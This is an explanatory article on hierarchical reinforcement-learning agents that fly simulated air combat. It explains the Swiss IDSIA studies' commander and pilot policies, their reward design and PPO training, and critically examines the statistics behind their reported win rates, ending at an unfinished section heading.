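# Commander-and-subordinate AI agents in simulated air combat: how they are trained and tested, and what the results show about military autonomy

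## Dogfights, reinforcement learning and the division between commander and pilot

Hierarchical air-combat agents are computer programs that fly simulated fighter aircraft and split the job between two levels of control. A neural network called the commander policy, rather than a human officer, chooses whether each aircraft should fight or get away. Other networks, the low-level policies, steer each aircraft and fire its weapons. A policy is the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. Researchers train all these networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

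The main example is a series of Swiss studies. Ardian Selmonaj and three colleagues at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, wrote the first two with two authors from armasuisse, the federal defence procurement office. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr et al., 2023) introduced the design, and the same six authors revised and extended it in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

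The stated purpose of the 2025 article is to find effective courses of action in preset simulated scenarios, so that people can explore defence situations at low cost and without harm if they fail. A tool for studying tactics needs less proof behind it than a system that would fly real aircraft. However, the authors do not keep these two uses entirely separate, since their 2023 paper motivates the design partly with the example of drones in modern warfare, which act on their own even without a link to any central controller.

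### The geometry of a dogfight

"Dogfight" is the popular name for combat within visual range, where the opponents are close enough to see each other. Beyond visual range, crews depend on radar and long-range missiles. The US Navy still teaches dogfighting despite these missiles. According to its training manual, the Naval Air Training Command's *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), American crews in Vietnam often could not use their long-range missiles and had to fight close in. The manual lists several ways this could happen now, including jamming, restrictive rules of engagement and a crew setting a switch wrongly.

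A fighter's cannon points forward, so to use it the pilot has to bring the nose onto the opponent, preferably while the opponent's nose points somewhere else. The position that meets both conditions is behind the opponent's tail. Another Navy text, *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Theory*, describes fighter maneuvering as solving problems of range, angle and closure (how fast the gap shrinks) in order to use a weapon or keep the opponent from using one. The 2016 manual specifies the position to aim for as a cone of air 2,000 to 4,000 feet behind the defender. An attacker who arrives there with speed and angle under control has an advantage the defender cannot take away.

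Two angles describe most of the geometry of a dogfight. The antenna train angle is the angle between an aircraft's heading and the line to the other aircraft, so zero means pointing straight at it. The aspect angle measures how far round the attacker is from the opponent's tail, so zero means directly behind. Suppose aircraft A flies one kilometre behind aircraft B and both head north. A's antenna train angle and aspect angle are both zero, while B's antenna train angle towards A is 180 degrees, so only A can shoot. If B turns around and the two meet head-on, A still points at its target, but A's aspect angle is now 180 degrees and B's antenna train angle is zero, so both can fire. A good position therefore requires being behind the enemy as well as pointing at it.

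The Swiss simulations simplify the cannon to a weapon engagement zone, a cone ahead of the aircraft inside which a shot can hit. The cone reaches 2 kilometres for the more agile of the two aircraft types, with a hit probability of 70 per cent, and 4.5 kilometres for the slower type, with a hit probability of 85 per cent. This gives the agile aircraft a reason to close in and the slower one a reason to shoot from further away.

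In a dogfight, each pilot tries to get behind the other. After two aircraft pass head-on, both may turn across the other's tail. They then chase each other around two separate circles, and the aircraft with the faster rate of turn tends to win. If one reverses its turn instead, they meet nose to nose again, and the aircraft with the tighter turn tends to win. Real pilots also trade height for speed and speed for height. The first two Swiss studies hold altitude constant, so their simulated aircraft can't make that trade but still compete by turning.

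Dogfighting also involves knowing how to leave a fight safely, which Navy pilots call "bugging out". Naval Air Training Command defines a fuel state, "joker", that leaves enough fuel for two minutes at high thrust so that a pilot can still bug out successfully. In a related manoeuvre, the extension, a pilot gains distance or angle either to leave or to bring a weapon to bear. An aircraft flying away from its opponent may therefore be escaping or setting up its next attack, and its heading at a single moment is not enough to tell which.

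### From pursuit games to learned tactics

Attempts to automate these decisions predate modern machine learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) begins its history of the field with the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who treated pursuit as a game in which both sides steer continuously and each tries to thwart the other. Computers of the period were not powerful enough to solve such games in real time. In 1968, NASA's Langley Research Center hired the company Decision Science to build a computer opponent for its flight simulator. *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) describes the result. At short intervals, the program extrapolated the opponent's flight path and calculated where several trial manoeuvres would put its own aircraft. It scored each outcome with a weighted sum of the answers to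 fifteen yes-or-no questions, such as "Can I see him?", and flew the manoeuvre with the highest score.

The scheme was crude in places, since nobody had tuned the weights systematically and users mostly left them all at one. Even so, Burgin and colleagues report that the program won most of its simulated fights against experienced fighter pilots. A later NASA evaluation, *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations* (1979), again found that it competed extremely well against highly trained pilots, and *Rule-based air combat simulation* (Burgin and Sidor, 1988) documented an improved version. Computers were therefore beating pilots in simulators about half a century ago, so such a victory does not by itself show what learning has added.

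Machine learning changed where the tactics come from. The programmers at Decision Science wrote the questions their program used to choose between maneuvers, so anyone could see why it preferred one turn to another. Later researchers used approximate dynamic programming, which estimates how good a position is for the rest of the fight, and then neural networks. By 2020, a network trained by reinforcement learning had beaten a US Air Force pilot in the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials.

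### How one aircraft learns

Reinforcement learning is easiest to follow with a single aircraft. At each time step, the agent observes its own position, speed and heading, the distance to the opponent, the angles described above and its remaining ammunition. The policy turns this observation into an action, which sets a turn and a speed and either fires or holds fire. The simulator then advances one step and returns a numerical reward, which is positive for events such as destroying the opponent and negative for events such as leaving the map. Training uses no examples of correct manoeuvres. It adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher total rewards become more likely.

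The total that the agent maximises is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between zero and one. A factor below one makes early rewards count for more and keeps the sum finite. Selmonaj and colleagues use 0.95, so a reward ten steps away keeps about 60 per cent of its value and one a hundred steps away about 0.6 per cent. An agent that acts at every step therefore has very little incentive to prepare for anything far ahead.

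The designer's purpose also affects training only through the reward. If the designer penalizes being shot down much more heavily than they reward a kill, the best-scoring policy may be to avoid other aircraft, and the network can learn to do this whatever the designer has named it.

Many systems, including the Swiss one, train two networks together. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much return to expect from a given situation, which provides a baseline for measuring whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, only the actor is used to fly the aircraft.

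### What several learners add

When several aircraft learn at once, each one's environment changes as the others change their behavior. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Suppose one aircraft has learned to attack from the left because its teammate always came from the right. If the teammate improves and starts to vary its approach, the first aircraft's tactic stops working, even though nothing about flight or weapons has changed.

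The second difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which aircraft's decisions earned a team's win. Selmonaj and colleagues encountered this when they tried a shared reward, in which each aircraft received its own reward plus half of what its teammates earned. Under individual rewards, the two aircraft types had scored about equally in training. With sharing, the agile, rocket-armed type scored higher and the other type lower, and in evaluation the shared scheme performed worst of the three reward designs they compared. They suspect "lazy agents", which collect reward for their teammates' work. The training curves alone would be weak evidence for this, since adding teammates' rewards may change the scale of the score, but the evaluation avoids that problem because it counted fights won and lost.

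The usual remedy for the moving-target problem is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic receives the observations and actions of all the aircraft, so it can attribute a sudden drop in reward to a teammate's new behaviour. With only one aircraft's observations, that drop would look like noise. Each actor learns to act on only its own local observations, so the policies can later run without a data link to the rest of the team. Pierron and Lahire call this approach the dominant one in the field. The simpler alternative, in which each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of the environment, can become unstable when the agents' outcomes depend closely on one another.

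The arrangement helps only while the agents are learning. In their 2023 study, Selmonaj and colleagues include no explicit communication channel, so any coordination in a fight has to come from what the networks learned in training.

### Why researchers split command from control

The commander is based on an older idea, the option, which is a skill that runs for a while before anyone has to decide again. An option has a start condition, a policy and a stopping condition. For example, a dispatcher might tell a van driver to refuel. The order makes sense only if a filling station is within reach (the start condition). The driver knows how to get there and fill the tank without further instructions (the policy). The job ends when the tank is full or the station turns out to be shut (the stopping condition), and then the dispatcher chooses again.

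In the 2025 article, the commander policy acts as the dispatcher, and its options are to escape or to attack one of the two nearest opponents. The chosen low-level policy normally runs for ten time steps. It stops early if any aircraft goes down, if one of the team's own aircraft comes within five kilometres of the map's edge, or if an aircraft on either side reaches a good firing position. The commander then chooses again based on the new situation.

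One argument for this arrangement is that dodging a shot takes moments, while the choice of whom to attack plays out over a much longer period. A flat agent (a single network that learns both) has to handle the two at the same tempo. This makes distant rewards count for less in training, because the discount factor shrinks a reward's value with each decision before it. For a commander that chooses every ten steps, a reward one hundred steps away is only about ten decisions away. With a discount factor of 0.95, it keeps 60 per cent of its value, compared with 0.6 per cent for the flat agent. This calculation assumes that the discount applies once per decision, which is suggested but not explicitly stated in the published training procedure.

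Another argument for separating commander from pilot is that trained policies can be reused. The number of possible joint situations and actions grows exponentially with the number of aircraft, so learning each combination from scratch soon becomes impractical. In the Swiss design, all aircraft of one type share one fight policy and one escape policy, and a single commander network serves both types. The team can therefore grow without new networks.

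Selmonaj and colleagues also like the design's fit with military organisation. They argue that a unit must make decisions such as whether to fire or duck by itself and at once, while a higher level should plan the mission with information from all available units. This is a sensible reason for choosing the design, but it isn't evidence that the design works well. The design also resembles a military hierarchy less closely than the word "commander" suggests. The program runs the standard commander separately for each aircraft, and in the 2025 version the commander observes only that aircraft, the two nearest opponents and the two nearest friends. This is closer to having an identically trained tactical adviser in every cockpit than to having one officer direct the whole battle.

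The word "command" can also mislead. A human pilot ordered to attack knows what the order is for, but here the order just switches on a low-level policy that turns observations into manoeuvres. The third study in the series, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the commander three such policies and states that the commander has no direct control over steering. "Fight" therefore means whatever the fight policy does in a given situation, which Selmonaj and colleagues noticed sometimes included fleeing.

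## How the fight, escape and commander policies are built and trained

Selmonaj and colleagues first train the fight and escape policies in fights of two against two. They then keep those policies' networks unchanged while they train the commander to use them in fights of three against three. The commander therefore has to work with whatever behavior the two policies have learned, which depends on how the simulator works, which events earn or lose points, and which opponents the policies trained against.

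### The simulator

The simulator is a lightweight Python program that holds altitude constant and tracks only a speed and a direction for each aircraft. It leaves out lift and drag, so a hard turn costs no speed. Both aircraft types derive from the French Rafale fighter, with different limits:

| | Agile type | Slower type |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100–900 knots | 100–600 knots |
| Maximum turn rate | 5° per second | 3.5° per second |
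| Cannon cone | 10°, reaching 2 km | 7°, reaching 4.5 km |
| Hit probability inside the cone | 70% | 85% |
| Rockets | yes | no |

A rocket always destroys an aircraft if it gets within about ten metres of it.

At the maximum turn rate, the agile aircraft flies a full circle in 72 seconds and the slower one in 103. The published limits do not tie turn rate to speed, so an aircraft that slows down can turn at the same rate in a tighter circle. The agile type needs a radius of about 5.3 kilometres at 900 knots, but only about 590 metres at 100 knots. A real aircraft loses lift as it slows, which eventually reduces its turn rate, so braking is more useful in this simulator than it would be in real flight.

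The program typically advances 0.1 seconds per step, but the steps in training were probably longer. The shortest training fights last 200 steps, which would be only 20 seconds at that rate. Even at 900 knots, an aircraft covers only about 9 kilometres in 20 seconds, and the two teams start in opposite halves of a map 30 kilometres across. It is therefore safer to measure the fights in steps than in seconds.

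Each team has at least one aircraft of each type, and the program picks the starting positions and headings at random. A fight ends when one team has no aircraft left or time runs out. The program also destroys any aircraft that flies into the edge of the map. Real airspace has no such edge, but the designers had to train every policy to avoid it, and a good part of the reward design deals with this.

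### What the fight policy observes and earns

The fight policy receives 27 numbers in the agile aircraft and 25 in the slower one, each scaled to between zero and one. They cover the aircraft's own position, speed, heading and ammunition, the position and motion of one opponent, the angles and distance between the two, and a few facts about the nearest friendly aircraft. The policy receives no information about any other opponent. The two extra numbers in the agile aircraft are how many rockets it has left and whether the next one is ready.

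At each step the network selects one of 13 heading changes, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right in steps of 15, one of nine speeds, and whether to fire the cannon. For the agile type, it also selects whether to fire a rocket. That makes 468 possible actions for the agile aircraft and 234 for the slower one. The turn-rate limit still applies, so the agile type needs at least 18 seconds to turn 90 degrees.

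The only positive reward is for destroying an opponent. Selmonaj and colleagues give it as

kill reward = A + (c_max − c_rem) / c_max

Here A is the opponent's antenna train angle towards the attacker, scaled so that 180 degrees equals 1. It's highest when the opponent's nose points directly away from the attacker, meaning the attacker is on its tail. In the second term, c_max is the number of rounds at the start and c_rem is the number left, counting cannon shots and rockets together.

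Suppose an agile aircraft starts with the standard 200 cannon shots and five rockets, gets directly behind an opponent and destroys it with its second cannon shot. A is 1 and the ammunition term is 2/205, or about 0.01, so the reward is 1.01. If the aircraft had first fired 100 shots at nothing, the ammunition term would be 102/205, or about 0.50, and the same kill would earn 1.50.

Selmonaj and colleagues introduce the term to encourage efficient fighting, but as printed it rewards wasting ammunition. The effect is not trivial. With a hit probability of 70 per cent, a pilot who waits until the target is inside the cone needs one or two shots on average, so nearly all heavy ammunition use comes from firing outside it.

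The range printed beside the formula, 1 to 2, doesn't match it either, because the two terms add up to between about 0 and 2. A head-on kill with the second shot would earn only 0.01, because A is zero when the opponent's nose points straight at the attacker. A head-on kill with the last round would earn 1.00, about the same as the careful shot from behind. If the networks trained on this formula, the reward for spraying ammunition competed with the reward for attacking from behind.

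This may be only a notation error. Replacing the second term with c_rem / c_max would reward saving ammunition, as the text describes. But Selmonaj and colleagues had already printed the same formula in 2023, so any error was not introduced in the revision. The README for their published code, *Heterogeneous Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), explains how to run the training but gives no reward formula, so it does not settle which version the program used. The later three-dimensional design in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* drops the term and deducts 0.1 for every shot, which suggests that saving ammunition was always the aim.

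The penalties are simpler. An aircraft loses 2 points when an opponent destroys it, 2 when it destroys a friendly aircraft and 5 when it leaves the map. The penalty for being destroyed is new in the 2025 version. In the 2023 version, an aircraft that was shot down lost only the chance of further kills. Selmonaj and colleagues chose the values so that rewards for success would not outweigh penalties for failure. A kill worth the maximum of 2 points followed by the aircraft's own destruction totals zero, and two such kills followed by leaving the map total −1.

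The scheme gives no reward for approaching, aiming or staying alive, and an aircraft that never engages and never leaves the map scores zero. The discount factor of 0.95 halves a reward's value every 13 or 14 steps, so a careful tail shot worth 1.01 is worth only about 0.08 to an aircraft 50 steps from making it. Training fights last between 200 and 400 steps, so at the start of a fight the policy has little incentive to set up a kill. It has to learn backwards from the kill, as the critic gradually assigns value to the positions that tend to come before one.

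### The escape policy earns only penalties

The escape policy has the same controls as the fight policy, including the weapons, but it earns nothing for a kill. It can only lose points: 2 when an opponent destroys the aircraft, 2 for destroying a friend and 5 for leaving the map. The best possible score is zero, which it gets by avoiding all three until time runs out. It also has a reason to delay being destroyed, because later penalties are discounted. It loses 2 points if it is destroyed immediately, 1.20 if it is destroyed ten steps later and 0.15 if it is destroyed 50 steps later.

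The escape policy receives information about the two nearest opponents, and the fight policy about only one.

In 2023, Selmonaj and colleagues rewarded the escape policy for keeping its distance. It gained 0.01 points for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from an opponent, lost 0.01 for every step spent within 6 kilometres, and received no penalty for being shot down. For the 2025 article, they tested a distance reward ten times as large alongside the new penalties and found that the combination worked slightly worse than the penalties alone.

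They explain that at 0.1 points per step, 20 steps at long range earn 2 points, which cancels the penalty for being destroyed. A 300-step fight could earn up to 30. An aircraft could therefore keep its distance for a while, get shot down and still finish well ahead, so the penalty had little effect on what it learned. The revised reward is for survival itself, because distance is useful to an escaping aircraft only as a way to stay alive.

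### How the networks learn

Each aircraft type has its own fight and escape networks, although the two types share one layer. The fight network includes a self-attention module, which learns how much weight to give each part of the observation in light of the rest. The commander instead has a gated recurrent unit, which carries forward a summary of earlier observations so that the commander can respond to how the fight has developed as well as to its current state. The escape network has neither component.

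All of the policies learn by proximal policy optimisation, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The program runs the current policy until it has collected a batch of experience, 2,000 steps for the low-level policies and 1,000 for the commander. For every action in the batch, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic predicted. It then goes over the batch several times, adjusting the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

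Going over a batch repeatedly saves data but can wreck the policy. Suppose a wild shot happens to hit. Each pass over the batch makes wild shots more likely, and after enough passes the aircraft may be firing constantly on the strength of one lucky event. Proximal policy optimisation guards against this by maximising the average, over all actions in the batch, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

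In this formula, A is the advantage, and ρ (rho) is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Selmonaj and colleagues set ε (epsilon) to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the old policy chose a hard left turn with a probability of 10 per cent, and the turn worked out well, with an advantage of 0.5. Raising its probability to 12 per cent lifts this term from 0.5 to 0.6, but going beyond 12 per cent adds nothing until the program has collected new experience. If the turn had worked out badly, there would be no gain from lowering its probability below 8 per cent.

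Taking the minimum in the formula lets training correct updates that have gone the wrong way. Suppose the turn has an advantage of −0.5, but updates for other actions have raised its probability to 15 per cent. The clipped value is −0.6 and the unclipped value is −0.75. The formula uses the lower one, so training still pushes the probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three training runs on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method without any limit averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task. The clip therefore makes training much more stable, at least on tasks of that kind. It doesn't correct a badly chosen reward, however, and if the kill formula is printed correctly, the algorithm will move just as steadily towards wasting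 ammunition.

### Five levels of opponent

The fight policy trains through five levels of increasing difficulty and keeps what it has learned each time it moves up. Fights lengthen from 200 steps at the first level to 400 at the fifth. Training starts with easier fights because kills are the only positive reward. An untrained policy facing a skilled opponent would rarely score one, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

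At level 1 the policy only has to learn to approach and shoot, because the opponents hover over a fixed point, which a real Rafale cannot do. At level 2 the opponents move and fire at random. At level 3 they follow a hand-written script, and Selmonaj and colleagues report that combat skill improves fastest at this level.

The scripted opponent targets the nearest aircraft and turns towards it by a random fraction of the angle between its own heading and the target's direction. If the target is 60 degrees to the right and the fraction is 0.5, the opponent turns 30 degrees to the right. The more directly its nose points at the target, the more likely it is to fire. Two aircraft that both follow such a rule can circle each other forever, so the opponent also flees occasionally, at random times.

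From level 4, the opponents also use learned policies. At level 4 they fly with the fight policy from level 3, so the aircraft trains against an earlier version of its own policy. A known weakness of this method is that a policy can become very good at beating one particular opponent and forget how to beat others. As in rock-paper-scissors, each version may beat the last without any overall progress. Level 5 counters this with league play, in which the opponents use a mixture of earlier policies.

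The published descriptions of that mixture differ. The 2025 article lists the policies from levels 1 to 4, whereas the README lists the fight policies from levels 3 and 4 plus the escape policy. The README's list would explain its training order, which is fight levels 1 to 4, then escape against the level 3 script, then fight level 5. If the README is right, the finished fight policy has practised against opponents that are trying to get away. The latest update recorded for the code repository, IDSIA's *HHMARL 2D* (2023), is from September 2024, months before the article came out, so the code and the article may describe different stages of the work.

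The escape policy skips most of this and trains directly against the level 3 script, then against the finished fight policy from level 5. According to the README, that last stage is recommended but not crucial.

Throughout low-level training, the opponents carry 400 cannon shots and eight rockets, while the learners carry 200 and five. The extra ammunition makes the opponents harder to beat without improving their tactics.

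### What the commander can choose

The commander trains last and without a curriculum. It trains on a larger map, 50 kilometres across, and both sides carry the same weapons. The opposing team has no commander. Its aircraft use the same kinds of low-level policy, but at each round of commands the program picks between them at random, with a 75 per cent chance of fight and a 25 per cent chance of escape. The commander therefore learns to beat opponents that can fly well but attack or escape regardless of the situation.

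For each aircraft, the commander receives 34 numbers: the aircraft's own position, speed and heading, ten numbers for each of the two nearest opponents and five for each of the two nearest friends. It isn't told the aircraft's type or remaining ammunition, so it can order an attack by an aircraft that has no ammunition left. Selmonaj and colleagues justify using one commander for both types by saying that each aircraft has trained to handle any combat situation. That is a fair point about flying skill, but one type's cannon reaches more than twice as far as the other's, which surely matters when deciding whether to attack.

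The commander has three choices: escape, attack the nearest opponent or attack the second nearest. An attack command starts the fight policy and determines which opponent's data go into it. The fight policy receives no other instruction.

The commander gains 1 point when its aircraft destroys an opponent. It loses 1 when the aircraft is destroyed and 2 when it leaves the map. Shooting down a friend costs it nothing. On top of this come small bonuses and penalties for the command itself, which changed a good deal between the two versions:

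| Commander design | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents observed | three | two |
| Choices | escape, or attack one of three | escape, or attack one of two |
| Leaving the map | −5 | −2 |
| Bonus for an attack command (+0.1) | opponent within 5 km, nose within 30° of it, and aircraft within 50° of its tail | chosen opponent within 5 km and nose within 15° of it |
| Bonus for an escape command (+0.1) | none | opponent within 5 km with its nose within 15° of the aircraft, whose own nose is more than 30° off |
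| Choosing an opponent no longer in the fight | no penalty | −0.1 |

Under the 2023 rule, an aircraft in a good position earned the bonus for any attack command, even one to attack a different opponent. Under the 2025 rule, only a command to attack the opponent in front of the nose earns it, which makes more sense. But the new rule also drops the requirement to be near the opponent's tail, so a head-on approach now qualifies, even though both aircraft can shoot. The 5-kilometre limit is also loose, since neither cannon can reach that far.

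These bonuses depend on the command, not on what the aircraft does next. If the commander orders an attack from a good position and the fight policy turns away, the commander still receives the 0.1 bonus. The bonus therefore teaches the commander to give the order that the designers consider right in that position.

### When the commander decides again

The events that can end a command before its ten steps are up changed slightly between the two versions. The 2025 version reduced the limit for approaching the map's edge from 6 kilometres to 5. It also dropped the 2023 trigger for two opponents both being within 5 kilometres and pointing at the same aircraft.

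The remaining triggers may go off very often. On a map 50 kilometres across, the strip within 5 kilometres of the edge covers 36 per cent of the area, and a single aircraft inside it ends all current commands. The published procedure does not make clear whether an event counts only when it begins or at every step while it lasts. If it counts at every step, the commander will often choose every step or two rather than every ten, and will lose much of the longer planning horizon that was an argument for having a commander.

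It would also make the bonuses larger than they look. A good firing position that lasts ten steps would then cover ten decisions, each earning 0.1. After discounting, the total is about 0.8 points, nearly as much as a kill.

### One decision, worked through

In one example, an agile aircraft has one opponent 4 kilometres ahead and another 4.8 kilometres behind. The aircraft's nose is 10 degrees off the opponent ahead, which would have to turn 120 degrees to shoot back. The opponent behind has its nose 8 degrees off the aircraft, which would have to turn 140 degrees to face it.

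The commander earns 0.1 for ordering an attack on the opponent ahead, because that opponent is within 5 kilometres and within 15 degrees of the aircraft's nose. It also earns 0.1 for ordering an escape, because the opponent behind is close and pointing at the aircraft, which faces away from it. It earns nothing for ordering a turn to attack the opponent behind. Under the 2023 rules, no command would have earned a bonus here, because the aircraft is 60 degrees off the tail of the opponent ahead and the limit was 50.

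With the bonuses level, the choice depends on the kills and losses that the commander has learned to expect. The article gives no such probabilities, so take some invented ones. Suppose that attacking the opponent ahead leads to a kill half the time and to the loss of the aircraft 30 per cent of the time, while escaping leads to its loss 10 per cent of the time. Ignoring everything that happens later, the two choices are worth:

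attack: 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.3

escape: 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

The commander would learn to attack. If the risk of loss during the attack were 70 per cent instead, attacking would be worth −0.1 and escape would be the better command.

The size of that risk depends partly on which type of aircraft is behind. The slower type, with its long-range cannon, has to close only 300 metres before it can fire. The agile type would need to close 2.8 kilometres to use its cannon, though it might have rockets. The commander has to infer the type from indirect signs such as speed, because its observation doesn't include it.

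If the commander does order the attack, the fight policy receives data about the opponent ahead and the nearest friendly aircraft, but not about the opponent behind. Only the commander can still respond to that threat. It gets the chance almost at once, because the current command ends when an aircraft on either side reaches a good firing position. The commander may then switch the aircraft to escape. If it repeats the attack command, the fight policy still receives no data about the opponent behind.

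## What the two-dimensional experiments measured

After training, Selmonaj and colleagues run each policy through 1,000 simulated fights and count the wins, losses and draws. A team wins when no opponents are left and loses when it has no aircraft left. If both teams still have aircraft when time runs out, the fight is a draw.

These categories leave out how many aircraft each side lost and how it lost them. A team that loses two of its three aircraft before destroying the last opponent gets the same win as a team that loses none. A draw may end with three aircraft against one, or with no aircraft hit on either side. An opponent that destroys itself by flying off the map counts toward a win just as a kill does.

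The standard test of the commander uses the same set-up as its training, with three aircraft against three opponents that fight or escape at random, fighting about three times as often as they escape. The two teams differ only in their orders, since both fly with the same trained policies and carry 300 cannon shots per aircraft, plus eight rockets for the agile type.

If the program also drew the orders for the commander's team at random, the two teams would win about equally often over many fights. The only difference between them would be slight: only the commander's own aircraft trigger a new round of orders when they get close to the edge. Clearly more wins than losses is therefore evidence that the commander's choices are better than random ones.

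### The main results

In the 2023 study, Selmonaj and colleagues found such a surplus only for small teams. As they added aircraft, more battles ended in draws, and wins and losses were about even, which they note could be expected without a commander. They suspected that the commander had too little information about large battles, since it observed only three opponents around each aircraft. They also pointed to the opponents' random switches between fighting and fleeing, and to chance differences in how many of the stronger, agile aircraft each team got.

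The 2025 results are better and much more detailed. The best commander won 63.7 per cent of its fights, lost 16.2 per cent and drew 20.1 per cent. It chose to fight in 87.1 per cent of its commands.

Selmonaj and colleagues arrived at this version by training 16 commanders, one for every combination of four design choices. A commander could observe two opponents or three. It could choose which opponent to attack, or only order an attack on the nearest. Its training could include or omit the small bonuses for well-timed commands. It could run separately for each aircraft, or be a single global network that takes in all three aircraft's observations and issues all three commands. All figures below are percentages, and results are listed as win / loss / draw.

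| Opponents observed | Chooses target | Bonus | Separate commanders | Fight commands | Global commander | Fight commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 63.7 / 16.2 / 20.1 | 87.1 | 59.1 / 16.5 / 24.4 | 88.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | 55.9 / 20.2 / 23.9 | 82.2 | 60.6 / 16.6 / 22.8 | 82.1 |
| 2 | no | yes | 53.5 / 18.4 / 28.1 | 71.1 | 53.4 / 18.2 / 28.4 | 78.7 |
| 2 | no | no | 48.9 / 21.1 / 30.0 | 69.3 | 54.3 / 17.9 / 27.8 | 77.3 |
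| 3 | yes | yes | 48.2 / 26.3 / 25.5 | 84.9 | 59.9 / 16.9 / 23.2 | 93.7 |
| 3 | yes | no | 47.4 / 26.7 / 25.9 | 91.2 | 55.5 / 18.8 / 25.7 | 84.8 |
| 3 | no | yes | 43.3 / 28.6 / 28.1 | 76.5 | 48.8 / 17.4 / 33.8 | 72.3 |
| 3 | no | no | 42.7 / 28.2 / 29.1 | 75.9 | 42.7 / 19.1 / 38.2 | 68.4 |

Letting the commander observe a third opponent causes the largest drop from the best version, cutting its wins to 48.2 per cent. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest that the task is easier to learn with only two opponents in view, although a commander that sees three could ignore the furthest one. The 2023 commander also observed three opponents, chose its target and received a bonus, so the 48.2 per cent version is the most similar to it in the table, though the reward rules had since changed.

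Taking away the commander's choice of target reduces the win rate to 53.5 per cent. When it can choose, the commander mostly picks the nearest opponent, but fairly often the second nearest. Training without the bonuses gives a win rate of 55.9 per cent. A global commander wins 59.1 per cent of the time when trained with the bonuses and 60.6 per cent when trained without them.

### Chance in the fights and chance in training

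Some of these differences could be luck. With 1,000 fights, the 95 per cent margin of error on the best result is

1.96 × √(0.637 × 0.363 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin on a difference between two commanders is larger, about 4.3 points, because both scores are uncertain. The effects of the third opponent (15.5 points), the choice of target (10.2) and the bonuses (7.8) are all well outside it. The lead over the global commander with bonuses, 4.6 points, is barely outside, and the lead over the global commander without them, 3.1 points, is inside. The winning score is also the highest of 16, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that was a bit lucky.

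This margin covers only chance in the fights. Training also involves chance, because random numbers set the network's starting weights, the actions it tries and the fights it practises on. A random seed fixes those numbers, so training the same design with another seed produces a different commander. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn in randomly generated worlds, separates these kinds of error because they need different remedies. Another 10,000 fights would measure this commander more precisely, but only training the design again with other seeds would show whether it reliably produces commanders this good.

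Neither Swiss article mentions training any version more than once, and the instructions in IDSIA's code repository describe a single pass through the training stages. This is common. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found that 38 did not discuss multiple training runs. It recommends at least five. *CRAX* (2026) tested methods for safe reinforcement learning using up to 20 runs with different random seeds, and found little benefit beyond five on most tasks. On two tasks, however, the next 17 runs showed that the first three had agreed only by chance.

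The articles don't report how much the commanders vary between runs, so the possible effect here can only be estimated using a figure from other research. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on the reinforcement learning of language models, estimates that it takes 16 runs of each design to establish a 5-point difference and about a hundred to establish a 2-point one. With conventional statistical thresholds, this implies a standard deviation between runs of about 5 points. If the Swiss commanders varied as much, single runs of two equally good designs could differ by 14 points by chance. Of the differences from the best version, only the 15.5 points for the third opponent is larger than that.

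Fortunately, the table contains a partial substitute for repeated runs. Each of the 16 commanders had its own training run, so each design choice can be judged from eight pairs of commanders that are otherwise alike:

| Change | Average effect on wins, in points | Pairs in which wins rose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | +7.8 | 8 of 8 |
| Observing two opponents instead of three | +7.6 | 7 of 8 |
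| Adding the bonuses | +2.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Separate commanders instead of a global one | −3.8 | 2 of 8, with one tie |

Together, the eight pairs give much stronger evidence that choosing the target helps than any single pair could. If the choice made no difference, all eight would differ in the same direction less than 1 per cent of the time. The gains are also fairly similar, from 4.7 to 12.8 points, so these commanders may vary less between runs than the borrowed figure suggests. Observing only two opponents also appears to be a real advantage, mainly for separate commanders.

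The results for the bonuses are less clear. Selmonaj and colleagues write that the bonuses generally helped separate commanders and hurt global ones. Their table supports this only for global commanders that observe two opponents. When the global commander observed three, the bonuses raised its wins by 4.4 and 6.1 points.

Their preference for separate commanders rests on the top row of the table. That narrow win, from one pair of training runs, is the only evidence that separate commanders fight better. Elsewhere in the table, the global commander usually does as well or better. It loses at most 19.1 per cent of its fights, while separate commanders lose up to 28.6 per cent. There is still a good practical reason to prefer separate commanders, because a global network only fits the team size it was built for.

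Even the full table doesn't account for chance in training the fight and escape policies, because all 16 commanders apparently used the same ones. If another training run had produced a somewhat different fight policy, every row might have changed.

### What the commander adds

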